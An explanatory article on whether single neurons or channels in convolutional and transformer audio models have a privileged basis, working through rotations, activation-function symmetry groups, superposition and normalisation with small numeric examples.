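# Neurons or arbitrary directions: privileged bases in convolutional and transformer audio models

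## Channels, neurons, bases and directions in audio networks

An audio neural network turns a recording into lists of numbers and computes its output, such as a transcript or the label "dog bark", from those lists. Interpretability research tries to establish what the numbers represent. If a layer holds 768 numbers for a moment of speech, number 412 might have a meaning of its own, perhaps rising whenever the speaker whispers. Or it might be like one coordinate on a map whose grid was drawn at a random angle. The two coordinates together fix a place, but no road or river follows the grid lines, and one coordinate alone is of little use.

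A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from any rotated set. If a layer has one, there is at least a reason to inspect its numbers one at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that single numbers often match recognisable properties in the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional network for images, but rarely seem to in large language models, which are transformers. Audio research uses both kinds of network, so it helps to follow one clip through each.

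### A clip in a convolutional network

Many audio models start from a spectrogram, a grid of sound energies with time along one axis and frequency along the other. *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) uses 128 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, so a one-second spoken command becomes a 128-by-100 grid.

A convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid. A hypothetical filter might cover three bands by three columns, with weight 2 in each cell of the middle row and −1 in each cell of the rows above and below. At every position, the layer multiplies each weight by the energy under it and adds up the products. With energies scaled from 0 to 1, a steady tone at full energy in the middle band gives 6, the same tone one band higher gives −3, and a burst of noise that fills all nine cells equally gives 0.

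The network then applies an activation function. The common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the −3 becomes 0. ReLU is an *elementwise nonlinearity*, meaning it acts on each coordinate separately. Pooling then shrinks the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block of cells.

A *channel* is one filter's output across time and frequency. A layer with 64 filters has 64 channels, so it holds 64 numbers at each position. Those numbers form an *activation vector*, the list of values a network computes at one stage for one time step or patch of sound.

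### The same clip in a transformer

Gong and colleagues' Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) cuts the spectrogram into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 cells, each spanning 16 frequency bands and about 160 milliseconds. Their formula for the number of patches in a clip of *t* seconds is 12⌈(100*t* − 16)/10⌉, which gives 108 for the one-second command. A linear map, which computes only weighted sums, converts each patch's 256 energies into 768 numbers, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. Other audio transformers start from short time frames instead of patches but otherwise work in much the same way. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the patch step is technically a convolution with a large filter, but the lack of an activation function after it matters more here than whether it is called a convolution.

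The 768 numbers then pass through 12 layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other patches, while the feed-forward part processes each patch's vector on its own. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning of Audio Spectrogram Transformers* (2023) gives the update as

x̂ = x + Attention(LN(x)), and then x′ = x̂ + FF(LN(x̂)),

where LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. This running total is the *residual stream*. Because a sum needs terms of equal length, the stream stays 768 numbers wide from the first layer to the last, as *Synthesizer Sound Matching Using Audio Spectrogram Transformers* (2024) explains.

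Inside the feed-forward part the vector gets temporarily wider. Without the constant terms, and with x now standing for the normalised input, the formula in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, is

FF(x) = g(x W_in) W_out.

The matrix W_in turns 768 numbers into 3,072. The function g, usually GELU (a smoothed relative of ReLU), acts on each of them separately, and W_out brings the result back to 768. The 3,072 values just after g are the layer's *neurons*. The same formula, rewritten as a sum, shows what a neuron does:

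FF(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂,

where n₁ is the activation of neuron 1 and w₁ is the first row of W_out. Each neuron, in other words, adds its own fixed vector of 768 numbers to the stream, in proportion to how active it is.

So "number 412" could be a channel of a convolutional layer, a coordinate of the residual stream or a neuron in a feed-forward layer, and the answer for one may not hold for the others. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for values that come directly after an elementwise nonlinearity, and the same usage applies below. *Unit* means any single coordinate that a study examines. The literature uses "neuron" more loosely. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024), which labels the units of audio transformers automatically, uses it for the outputs of linear layers generally, whether or not a nonlinearity follows.

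### Bases, directions and rotations

A *basis* is a set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers. The *standard basis* has one axis for each number the code stores. A *direction* is the way an arrow from zero points, and a vector of length 1 is enough to specify it. The *projection* of an activation vector onto a direction is how far the activation vector extends along it, calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. For a vector of two numbers, the first stored number is the projection onto the direction (1, 0).

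Imagine a layer with two coordinates that represents barks along (1, 0) and whistles along (0, 1). A bark of strength 3 produces the vector (3, 0). Now turn both directions by 45 degrees and leave the axes where they are. Barks lie along (0.71, 0.71), whistles along (−0.71, 0.71), and the same sounds produce different numbers:

| Sound | Directions along the axes | Directions at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
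| Bark, strength 3 | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) |
| Whistle, strength 3 | (0, 3) | (−2.12, 2.12) |
| Bark 3 with whistle 1 | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |

This is a *rotation*, which turns every vector by the same angle and preserves lengths and the angles between vectors. It destroys no information, so projecting (1.41, 2.83) onto the bark direction gives 3 again, up to rounding, and projecting it onto the whistle direction gives 1. But the second stored number is 2.12 for both a bark and a whistle, so someone who looks only at that number cannot tell them apart.

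If a layer's activations are rotated, a linear layer downstream can compensate by applying the inverse rotation to its weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) conclude that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives no coordinate special status, because layers read from and write to the stream only through linear maps (they fold layer normalisation into those maps). This equivalence no longer holds when an elementwise nonlinearity follows the rotation. ReLU leaves (0, 3) unchanged, but rotating that vector by 45° gives (−2.12, 2.12), which ReLU changes to (0, 2.12).

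### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

A *feature* is roughly a property of the sound that the network represents, and its *feature direction* is the direction in activation space that represents it. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) reports features for laughter, whispering and environmental noise in two speech models. It extracts them with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn a large set of directions. That features correspond to directions is a hypothesis with a fair amount of evidence. Under it, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Defining a feature precisely is harder. Elhage and colleagues consider any function of the input, then any property a human can understand, and settle for now on any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated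 neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. Its advantage is that it includes features nobody has a word for.

A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated properties. Wu and colleagues list the five clips that most strongly activate one unit of an AST: church bells, a clock alarm, a creaking door and two of clapping. For another unit, three of the top five are breaking glass, and the others are water drops and a mouse click. The first unit looks polysemantic and the second less so. But it can be hard to judge whether sounds are unrelated. All the sounds on the second list are short and sharp, so that unit may respond to abrupt onsets rather than to glass in particular. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, found the same difficulty in another audio transformer. They picked out the neurons most specific to each class of sound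 in two separate collections, and found that the cough neurons from one collection overlapped more with the dog neurons from the other than with its cough neurons. They suggest that some coughs sound like dogs. If so, a neuron that looks polysemantic when its sounds are grouped by source may be responding to acoustic properties those sounds share.

In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, it can represent barks, breaking glass and church bells in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. A bark of strength 1 projects to 1 on its own direction and to −0.5 on each of the others, and a ReLU then removes the negative values. This works as long as only one sound occurs at a time. When a bark and breaking glass coincide at full strength, each projects to 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore suits networks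 that can tolerate some error and whose features are *sparse*, meaning seldom active.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that compressed five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstructed them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the points of a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features.

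The pressure toward superposition is easy to see in audio transformers, though how much of it occurs is a separate question. The model that Kawamura and colleagues studied has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, connected by a stream of only 768 numbers. That is 48 neurons per number, but the ratio does not prove superposition, because many neurons could write along the same few directions.

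Superposition is one cause of polysemanticity, though writers sometimes define one by the other. Aparin and colleagues, for instance, explain "polysemantic" as meaning that a model learns more features than a layer has dimensions, which describes superposition. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), superposition inevitably produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise by chance or from features that sit at an angle to the neuron axes. With the bark and whistle at 45 degrees, the angle alone makes both coordinates polysemantic, since two features in two dimensions don't need superposition.

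### Three claims about a layer

These terms help separate three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that a layer's basis is privileged, is about how the network computes or learns. The second, that the layer's features align with that basis, is about the geometry of what the network has learned. The third, that the layer's single units are interpretable, also depends on whether people can describe what activates each unit.

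A basis can be privileged without any feature lying along its axes. If the two coordinates in the earlier example are ReLU neurons and barks lie along (0.71, 0.71), ReLU passes both positive values unchanged, so every bark activates both neurons equally. ReLU still makes the basis privileged, but the bark feature aligns with neither axis. Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis encourages features to align with it but doesn't guarantee that they will.

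Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, give an example of a privileged basis in which not every neuron was readable. They trained small classifiers of musical genres and instruments on 57 acoustic measurements per clip, and examined the 32 ReLU neurons in the last hidden layer. For each neuron, they searched for a description made of tags such as "soft" and "melodic". They accepted a description if at least half of the new clips that fitted it activated the neuron at 60% or more of its maximum. Several neurons passed, but not all 32, even though ReLU acts on each in the same way. The test is narrow because the vocabulary has only sixteen tags, so a neuron that fails may still respond to something a listener could name.

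A feature can also align with a neuron without making that neuron interpretable. Suppose a neuron tracks only the ratio of energy in two narrow frequency bands, which happens to distinguish two makes of microphone. The feature lies exactly along the neuron's axis, but a listener who plays the clips that activate the neuron most will hear speech, traffic and a piano, and will probably dismiss the neuron as noise. Two features may also share an axis. If barks and whistles both lie along (1, 0), each is perfectly aligned with the first neuron, but that neuron is polysemantic.

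A unit can look interpretable even when no feature aligns with it. In the earlier example with directions at 45 degrees, the second coordinate rises for both barks and whistles. If the test collection has many barks and no whistles, all of that coordinate's top clips will contain barks.

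## When an activation function singles out the coordinate axes

A researcher can check whether an architecture privileges a layer's basis without trained weights or recordings. They rotate the layer's activation vectors and ask whether a change to the next layer's weights could undo the rotation for every possible input. The basis is privileged if no such change exists; otherwise, the stored axes are one choice among infinitely many.

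### Why a linear layer has no special axes

Suppose one linear layer follows another with nothing in between. The first computes h = W₁x + b₁ and the second computes y = W₂h + b₂. To apply a rotation R to the hidden vector h, replace W₁ with RW₁ and b₁ with Rb₁. To compensate, replace W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, where R⁻¹ is the inverse rotation. The new output is

y′ = W₂R⁻¹(RW₁x + Rb₁) + b₂ = W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = y,

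because R⁻¹R cancels. The hidden numbers have changed and the output has not. If number 412 tracked whispering in the first network, it will usually track a mixture of things in the second, even though both networks produce the same transcript for every recording.

The cancellation works for any invertible matrix, including ones that stretch or shear the space. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words. Multiplying the embeddings by a random invertible matrix M and the following weights by M⁻¹ gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. Researchers can still interpret such vectors, but they have to find the interesting directions some other way, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a gender direction.

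"Toy Models of Superposition" uses a small network to compress artificial features into a few dimensions. The network computes h = Wx and then rebuilds the input as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Replacing W with OW, for any rotation O, rotates h but leaves the output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW. The ReLU doesn't single out the coordinate axes of h because it acts only on the output. One network can therefore have a privileged basis in some layers and not in others.

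### Why ReLU blocks the cancellation

With a ReLU between the two layers, and omitting constant terms, the original output is W₂ReLU(W₁x). The same substitution changes it to W₂R⁻¹ReLU(RW₁x), where the ReLU separates the two rotations, so R⁻¹ no longer multiplies R directly.

Suppose the first layer produces (2, −1). ReLU turns this into (2, 0). If a 45-degree rotation comes first, the vector becomes about (2.12, 0.71). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1). The second layer then receives −1 instead of 0.

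Perhaps some matrix other than R⁻¹ could repair this. Call it B. It would have to convert the rotated layer's output into the original layer's output for every input, and three inputs are enough to rule it out:

- For (2, −1), B must send (2.12, 0.71) to (2, 0).
- For (2, 1), which rotates to (0.71, 2.12), B must send (0.71, 2.12) to (2, 1).
- For (4, 0), which rotates to (2.83, 2.83), B must send (2.83, 2.83) to (4, 0).

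But (2.83, 2.83) is the sum of the first two rotated vectors, and B is linear, so B must also send it to (2, 0) + (2, 1) = (4, 1), and no matrix can meet both requirements.

### Which changes of axes survive

Some changes do pass through a ReLU. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which ones, for ReLU and for several other activation functions. For an elementwise function σ, they define the *intertwiner group* as

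G_σ = {invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z}.

In words, A belongs to the group if applying A before the activation function has the same effect as applying some B after it. The next layer can then absorb B⁻¹ into its weights, so the network's output doesn't change. The groups they derive are as follows, where a permutation reorders the coordinates and a scaling multiplies each one by its own number.

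| Activation function | Members of the intertwiner group |
|---|---|
| Identity (no activation function) | All invertible matrices |
| ReLU | Permutations combined with positive scalings |
| Leaky ReLU (negative values shrink instead of vanishing) | The same as for ReLU |
| Sigmoid | Permutations |
| Gaussian, proportional to exp(−x²/2) | Permutations combined with sign changes |
| Power xᵈ, with d at least 2 | Permutations combined with non-zero scalings |

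The top row is the linear case. For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a matrix that swaps two coordinates and doubles one of them, taking (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, 2x₁). Whether ReLU comes before or after the matrix, the result is (ReLU(x₂), 2ReLU(x₁)), because doubling a number doesn't change its sign. With a sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, doubling before and doubling after give different results. For example, sigmoid(2) is 0.88, while twice sigmoid(1) is 1.46.

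These remaining changes don't make individual neurons harder to interpret. A permutation renumbers the neurons, so the whisper detector might move from position 412 to position 7, and a scaling changes the size of its activations, but the detector is still a single coordinate. A rotation that mixes coordinates would spread it over several, but no row below the first includes such a rotation.

Transformers mostly use GELU, which is missing from the table, but a more general theorem in the same paper makes the calculation short. For any activation function that is neither constant nor linear, and that has a slope everywhere except at finitely many points, the group can contain only permutations combined with scalings of single coordinates. It remains to find the scale factors λ for which GELU(λx) = μGELU(x) holds for every x with some constant μ. GELU(x) is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability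 that a standard normal variable falls below x, so the condition is

λxΦ(λx) = μxΦ(x).

Dividing by x and letting x approach zero gives λΦ(0) = μΦ(0), so λ = μ. Then Φ(λx) = Φ(x) for every x, and because Φ is strictly increasing, λ must be 1. GELU therefore allows only permutations. For example, doubling the input from 1 to 2 does not double the output, since GELU(2) is about 1.95 and twice GELU(1) is about 1.68.

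In Theorem 3.3, Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU group consists of exactly the matrices that map the set of half-lines from zero along the positive coordinate axes onto itself. Conversely, if every member of the group maps some finite set of half-lines onto itself, each of those half-lines must lie along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction. For example, the set can't include the half-line through (1, 1), because doubling the first coordinate moves it to the half-line through (2, 1), tripling moves it to the one through (3, 1), and so on, and no finite set can contain all of these. The coordinate axes can therefore be worked out from the group alone.

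That converse doesn't carry over to GELU. There are only finitely many permutations, so any half-line has finitely many images under them, and the half-line through (1, 1) doesn't move at all. GELU's axes are still privileged, since a rotation that mixes coordinates doesn't pass through GELU either, but the symmetry group alone doesn't distinguish them from other directions. Godfrey and colleagues consider the theorem a potential justification for interpreting single activations, and they test that idea on image networks with and without a ReLU. The theorem doesn't provide that justification for a GELU transformer.

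They also tested whether the algebra matters in practice. They took a five-layer convolutional network that classified small photographs with about 87% accuracy and transformed the channels of one layer just before its ReLU. They either permuted the channels randomly and scaled them by random positive factors, or applied a random rotation or reflection. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Over ten repetitions, accuracy dropped significantly less for permutations and scalings than for rotations, so the later layers could not fully compensate for a rotation. This supports the theorem but does not show what any channel detects.

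### From privileged axes to readable neurons

The reasoning that leads from activation functions to the study of single neurons has four steps:

1. An elementwise nonlinearity breaks the rotational symmetry of a layer.
2. Training exploits the break.
3. The layer's features therefore lie along its axes.
4. A researcher can therefore read the layer's units one at a time.

We can prove that the activation function breaks the symmetry, but not that features will align with the axes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al.) blurs this distinction by calling a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with it, which already assumes something about training. *Toy Models of Superposition* more carefully says that an activation function "breaks the symmetry", *potentially* encouraging features to align with the axes. Defining a privileged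 basis by the broken symmetry leaves alignment as a question for experiments.

The theorem is about all possible inputs, which limits what it shows about the inputs a network actually receives. Suppose a layer adds 5 to both coordinates before its ReLU. The vector (2, −1) becomes (7, 4), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the 5 again. The same holds for every vector shorter than 5, however it is rotated first. If the network's real inputs never produce longer vectors, ReLU has no effect on them, and it singles out the axes only for inputs the network never receives.

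### Whether training exploits the broken symmetry

This happened in one of the toy experiments. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their compression network, so that it computed h = ReLU(Wx) and then ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W had been hard to interpret before, but now the features lined up with the neurons in a structured way, and many neurons represented one feature each. However, a hidden ReLU doesn't help a network that only has to reproduce its input. When they gave each hidden neuron an adjustable constant, training made all the constants positive and pushed the neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. When they removed the constants but supplied enough features, the network achieved a similar effect by averaging over many features.

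They therefore tried a task that needs the nonlinearity, which was to output the absolute value of each input feature. This takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Given three features and six neurons, the network learned this arrangement, with one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side.

The task also favors alignment. If a pair of neurons received the sum of two features rather than one, together they would compute |x₁ + x₂|. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, this gives 0, although the correct answers are |x₁| = 1 and |x₂| = 1. ReLU bends its input at a threshold on one axis, so a network that must treat one feature nonlinearly, without interference from others, works best with that feature on its own axis. The incentive to align is much weaker for a feature that the layer only passes along.

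Things other than the activation function can also favour the stored axes. Elhage and colleagues mention L1 regularisation, a training penalty on the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer. For a bark stored as (3, 0) the penalty is 3, while for the same bark at 45 degrees, (2.12, 2.12), it is 4.24. A penalty on the sum of the squares would be 9 in both cases, so it would favour neither. The optimizer may matter too. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report special axes that the architecture doesn't predict and provisionally attribute them to the Adam optimizer. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out influences of this sort. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, so it distinguishes between rescaled networks that compute the same function.

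### Whether features align

Superposition can prevent features from aligning with the coordinate axes even when the activation function encourages it, because features that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues describe the privileged basis and superposition as countervailing forces.

They trained the toy compression network with the hidden ReLU on ten features and five neurons, varying how rarely the features were active. When features were active often, the neurons tended to represent one feature each. As features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and over part of the range the same network contained both kinds. The absolute-value network behaved similarly with 100 features and 40 neurons, which are enough to compute 20 of the features exactly, using two neurons for each. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features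 were dense. Once they were sparse enough, the network represented more features in the layer than it had neurons and still computed useful approximations.

The axes still mattered under superposition in these experiments. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction has just one non-zero coordinate, and partially basis-aligned if every feature direction has only a few. In the compression network, the polysemantic solutions were mostly partially basis-aligned, with each feature assigned to a set of neurons. A rotation would destroy that structure too. But the networks are tiny, and Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of the compression network at each sparsity and showed the one with the lowest error, which they say reveals more structure. They consider it unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

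A stitching experiment by Godfrey and colleagues provides indirect evidence from trained networks. They trained pairs of convolutional image classifiers from different random starting points and joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other, allowing only a permutation of the ReLU channels and a positive scaling between the two halves. If both networks had put the same features on single channels, their channels would differ only in order and scale, and joining them this way would not reduce accuracy. These joined networks came within 10 percentage points of the originals' 91% accuracy at all but one layer. An unrestricted linear join lost almost no accuracy. Linear joins restricted to a low rank did significantly worse than the permutations, despite having more adjustable parameters.

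The first figure suggests that independently trained networks share a lot of structure along their axes, but the gap between the first two figures suggests that they don't share all of it. Godfrey and colleagues consider the gap consistent with polysemantic neurons, though some of it may arise because the search for the best permutation was approximate.

They repeated the experiment on five pairs of vision transformers, joining each pair after each block, where no activation function acts on the vector. The permutations and scalings performed badly there, as the theory predicts. The comparison is loose because vision transformers differ from convolutional networks in many other ways. They also attempted a stricter test that changed only the activation function, raising leaky ReLU's slope for negative values in steps from nearly 0 to 1, where it becomes the identity. The stitching results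 stayed similar until the slope reached 1, but accuracy had by then fallen from 89% to 42%, and they found the results difficult to interpret.

### Whether single units are readable

A neuron in superposition can be useful to the network and still mislead anyone who reads it alone. Elhage and colleagues found an instructive case inside the absolute-value network, which they call asymmetric superposition. One neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2 for their absolute values. Its activation is

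n = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂).

When x₂ is −1 and x₁ is 0, n is ½. The second output correctly receives 2 × ½ = 1, and the first receives a small error of ¼. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, n is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. Another neuron corrects this error by strongly suppressing the second output. This makes the sum negative, so the output ReLU sets it to zero.

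Feature 1 can raise this neuron's activation to 2, while feature 2 alone never raises it above ½. The examples that activate the neuron most strongly would therefore all contain feature 1, and the neuron would look monosemantic, although the network also uses it to compute feature 2. Elhage and colleagues report the same pattern in many neurons of the toy network, where one primary feature dominates the strongest activations and secondary features appear at lower activations. They note that researchers have described neurons in real language models similarly.

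In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues give three reasons they had expected language models' feed-forward neurons to be interpretable. GELU acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to align with neurons. The feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the residual stream, so features have less need to share neurons. Information can also bypass the layer through the residual stream, so the neurons don't have to carry all of it. The researchers had much less success interpreting these neurons than attention. The main exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a note added in 2023, Chris Olah cited further evidence that typical neurons in transformer language models are polysemantic. GELU breaks the symmetry for all these neurons, so the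 difficulty has to come from how features are spread across them, or from features that people have no words for.

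## Which activations in audio models have a privileged basis

The values of feed-forward neurons come directly from an activation function, but most vectors in an audio model don't. Whether the axes of those other vectors are privileged depends on every operation that produces or uses them, so the answer can differ between locations in the model.

The previous section rotated vectors before they entered an activation function. A rotation can be absorbed into the weights only if new weights can make the earlier layers produce the rotated vector and the later layers undo the rotation. The first condition can fail for a vector that comes out of an activation function. Suppose n = ReLU(W₁x), and the next layer computes W₂n. If n becomes Rn, the next layer can undo the rotation exactly by using W₂R⁻¹. But no choice of W₁ will produce Rn, because Rn can contain negative numbers and a ReLU never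 outputs one.

Engineers encounter this asymmetry when they compress language models. *ConQuR* (2026) describes a method that rotates activations to remove extreme values before storing them in fewer bits. The method merges the rotations into the weights in advance in the residual stream and on the path of attention's value vectors. Just before the feed-forward layer's second matrix, it has to apply the rotation while the model runs, because the activation function prevents the rotation from being merged into an earlier weight.

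### Convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU and pooling

Many convolutional audio classifiers repeat a sequence of convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU and pooling. CNN14, a widely used sound tagger from the PANNs family, is usually described this way. A rotation in these networks mixes the channels in the same way at every position of the grid.

Each filter in an ordinary convolution combines all the input channels, so the convolution's weights can absorb a rotation of its input or output channels, just as a linear layer's can. The other three operations act on each channel separately, but not all of them fix the axes.

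Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch of clips, which distinguishes the channel axes from other directions. For example, if two uncorrelated channels have standard deviations of 10 and 1, batch normalisation brings both to 1. If the channels are first rotated by 45 degrees, both have a standard deviation of about 7.1. Dividing by 7.1 and rotating back gives standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.14, so the 10-to-1 ratio remains. After training, the means and standard deviations are fixed, and batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another. The preceding convolution can absorb both operations, so batch normalisation no longer distinguishes the axes.

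Max pooling would single out the channel axes even in a network without ReLU, but average pooling never does. Suppose two neighbouring positions hold (3, 0) and (0, 2). Max pooling keeps the larger value in each channel and gives (3, 2). If we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, the positions hold (2.12, 2.12) and (−1.41, 1.41), max pooling gives (2.12, 2.12), and rotating back gives (3, 0) instead of (3, 2). Average pooling gives (1.5, 1) with or without the rotations, because it computes the same weighted sum in every channel.

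In a plain convolutional stack, the ReLUs give every hidden vector a privileged basis, since each vector is about to enter a ReLU or has recently left one. The last hidden layer may be an exception. If it is a linear embedding that feeds only a linear classifier, its axes are arbitrary, even if the network is convolutional throughout.

Speech recognisers of this kind often slide their filters along time only and treat the frequency bands as input channels. In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) studied an 11-layer example based on Wav2Letter, with 128 frequency bands as input. They remark that the order of the neurons has no meaning in the deeper layers. The order of the input bands does have meaning, because neighbouring bands hold neighbouring frequencies. The lack of a meaningful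 order in the deeper layers is the permutation symmetry described in the previous section, and it doesn't rule out a privileged basis. Krug and Stober don't name their activation function, but they search for inputs that maximise "pre-activations", so the network has one, and any of the usual choices would make the neurons a privileged basis.

### Skip connections and depthwise convolution

A ResNet adds each block's input to its output. In the standard version a ReLU follows the sum:

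x′ = ReLU(x + F(x)).

Godfrey and colleagues point out that a ResNet's skip connection adds channel 7 of a block's input to channel 7 of its output, so any change of axes must be the same on both sides of the block. The ReLU restricts that change to permutations and positive scalings, so ResNet channels are privileged. They also keep their numbers from one block to the next, unlike channels in a plain stack.

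Godfrey and colleagues also trained a 50-layer ResNet without the final ReLU in each block. Each block then computes x′ = x + F(x), the same form as the update to a transformer's residual stream. F begins and ends with convolutions that mix channels, and these can absorb a rotation of the block outputs. After training, nothing in the architecture distinguishes the axes of those outputs, although the network is still convolutional and still has ReLUs inside its blocks.

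ConvNeXt, a later image network with audio adaptations, seems at first to belong in the same category, because its block outputs don't pass through an activation function either. But in the usual design each block opens with a *depthwise* convolution, which gives every channel its own filter and lets no filter see any other channel. For a filter that covers two positions, the output is

y(t) = D₀x(t) + D₁x(t + 1),

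where D₀ and D₁ are diagonal matrices, with one filter weight per channel along the diagonal. If a rotation R acts on x, the layer can adapt only if RD₀R⁻¹ and RD₁R⁻¹ are diagonal too. Suppose channel 1 averages its two positions, with weights ½ and ½, while channel 2 takes their difference, with weights ½ and −½. Then D₁ has ½ and −½ on its diagonal. After a 45-degree rotation, the layer would need a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ½ everywhere else, so that each output channel reads the *other* input channel. A depthwise convolution can't do that.

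Only rotations that mix channels with identical filters remain symmetries. ConvNeXt's block outputs therefore have a privileged basis wherever the filters differ, even though the depthwise convolution is linear. An elementwise nonlinearity is sufficient to fix the axes, but not necessary. The symmetry groups of Godfrey and colleagues concern activation functions and don't cover this case, so ConvNeXt is a less clean comparison than the modified ResNet in the interpretability test they ran on both models.

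### Neurons and value vectors in the Audio Spectrogram Transformer

The AST has vectors of all kinds within a single layer. Its feed-forward neurons are the simplest case, because GELU allows only permutations.

Attention works differently. Each attention head computes a value vector v = W_V x for every patch and then, for each patch, a weighted average of all the value vectors:

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

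The weights a₁, a₂ and so on measure how much the patch attends to each of the others. Each weight is a single number, so it scales every coordinate of a vector equally. If we rotate each v to Rv, then z becomes Rz, and the head's output matrix can undo the rotation. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that this works for any invertible matrix, not just for rotations. A head's value vectors therefore have no privileged basis.

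The freedom to choose axes applies only within a head, because other heads have different attention weights. Whisper Small, a speech recogniser with the same width of 768, has 12 heads (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*), which gives 64 numbers per head. The architecture fixes the division into 12 blocks but not the axes within each block, so a researcher has a reason to study head 5 as a unit but no comparable reason to study coordinate 20 of its value vector.

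A head's queries and keys also have no privileged basis in the AST. The head's attention weights depend only on the dot products between queries and keys, which don't change if both are rotated the same way. Some newer transformers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position, so fewer rotations leave the dot products unchanged.

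### Normalisation and the residual stream

Every part of the AST writes to its residual stream and reads from it through linear maps, so the stream's axes are arbitrary if the normalisation step before each read also commutes with rotations.

RMSNorm, the simplest kind, rescales a vector of d numbers to a standard length:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so

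RMSNorm(Rx) = √d · Rx / ‖Rx‖ = R(√d · x / ‖x‖) = R · RMSNorm(x).

Rotating a vector before normalisation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, but the order matters when stretching one coordinate. Doubling the first coordinate of (3, 4) increases the vector's length from 5 to 7.2, a factor of 1.44, while doubling the first coordinate of (3, 0) doubles its length. Because the factor depends on the input, no fixed matrix can correct for it. With normalisation, a fixed matrix can therefore correct only for rotations and reflections, rather than for any invertible change of basis.

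*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for whole language models. The model's output stays the same for every input if we rotate the embedding by R, apply R to the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and apply R⁻¹ before every matrix that reads from it. The same rotation must apply from the embedding to the final layer, because each block adds its output to the stream, and both terms of the sum must use the same axes.

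Real normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). If we first rotate it by 45 degrees, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41), the gains leave that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, 1). A layer with unequal gains therefore does distinguish the axes when considered on its own. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) accordingly calls the freedom to rotate approximate, with an error that depends on the spread of the gains. In the AST, however, a matrix multiplication follows the normalisation, and its matrix can absorb the gains. The normalisation then has gains of 1, and rotating before or after it gives exactly the same result. *QuaRot* (2024) describes absorbing the gains as the step that comes before any rotation in practice. It assumes that normalisation comes at the start of each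 block, as it does in the AST.

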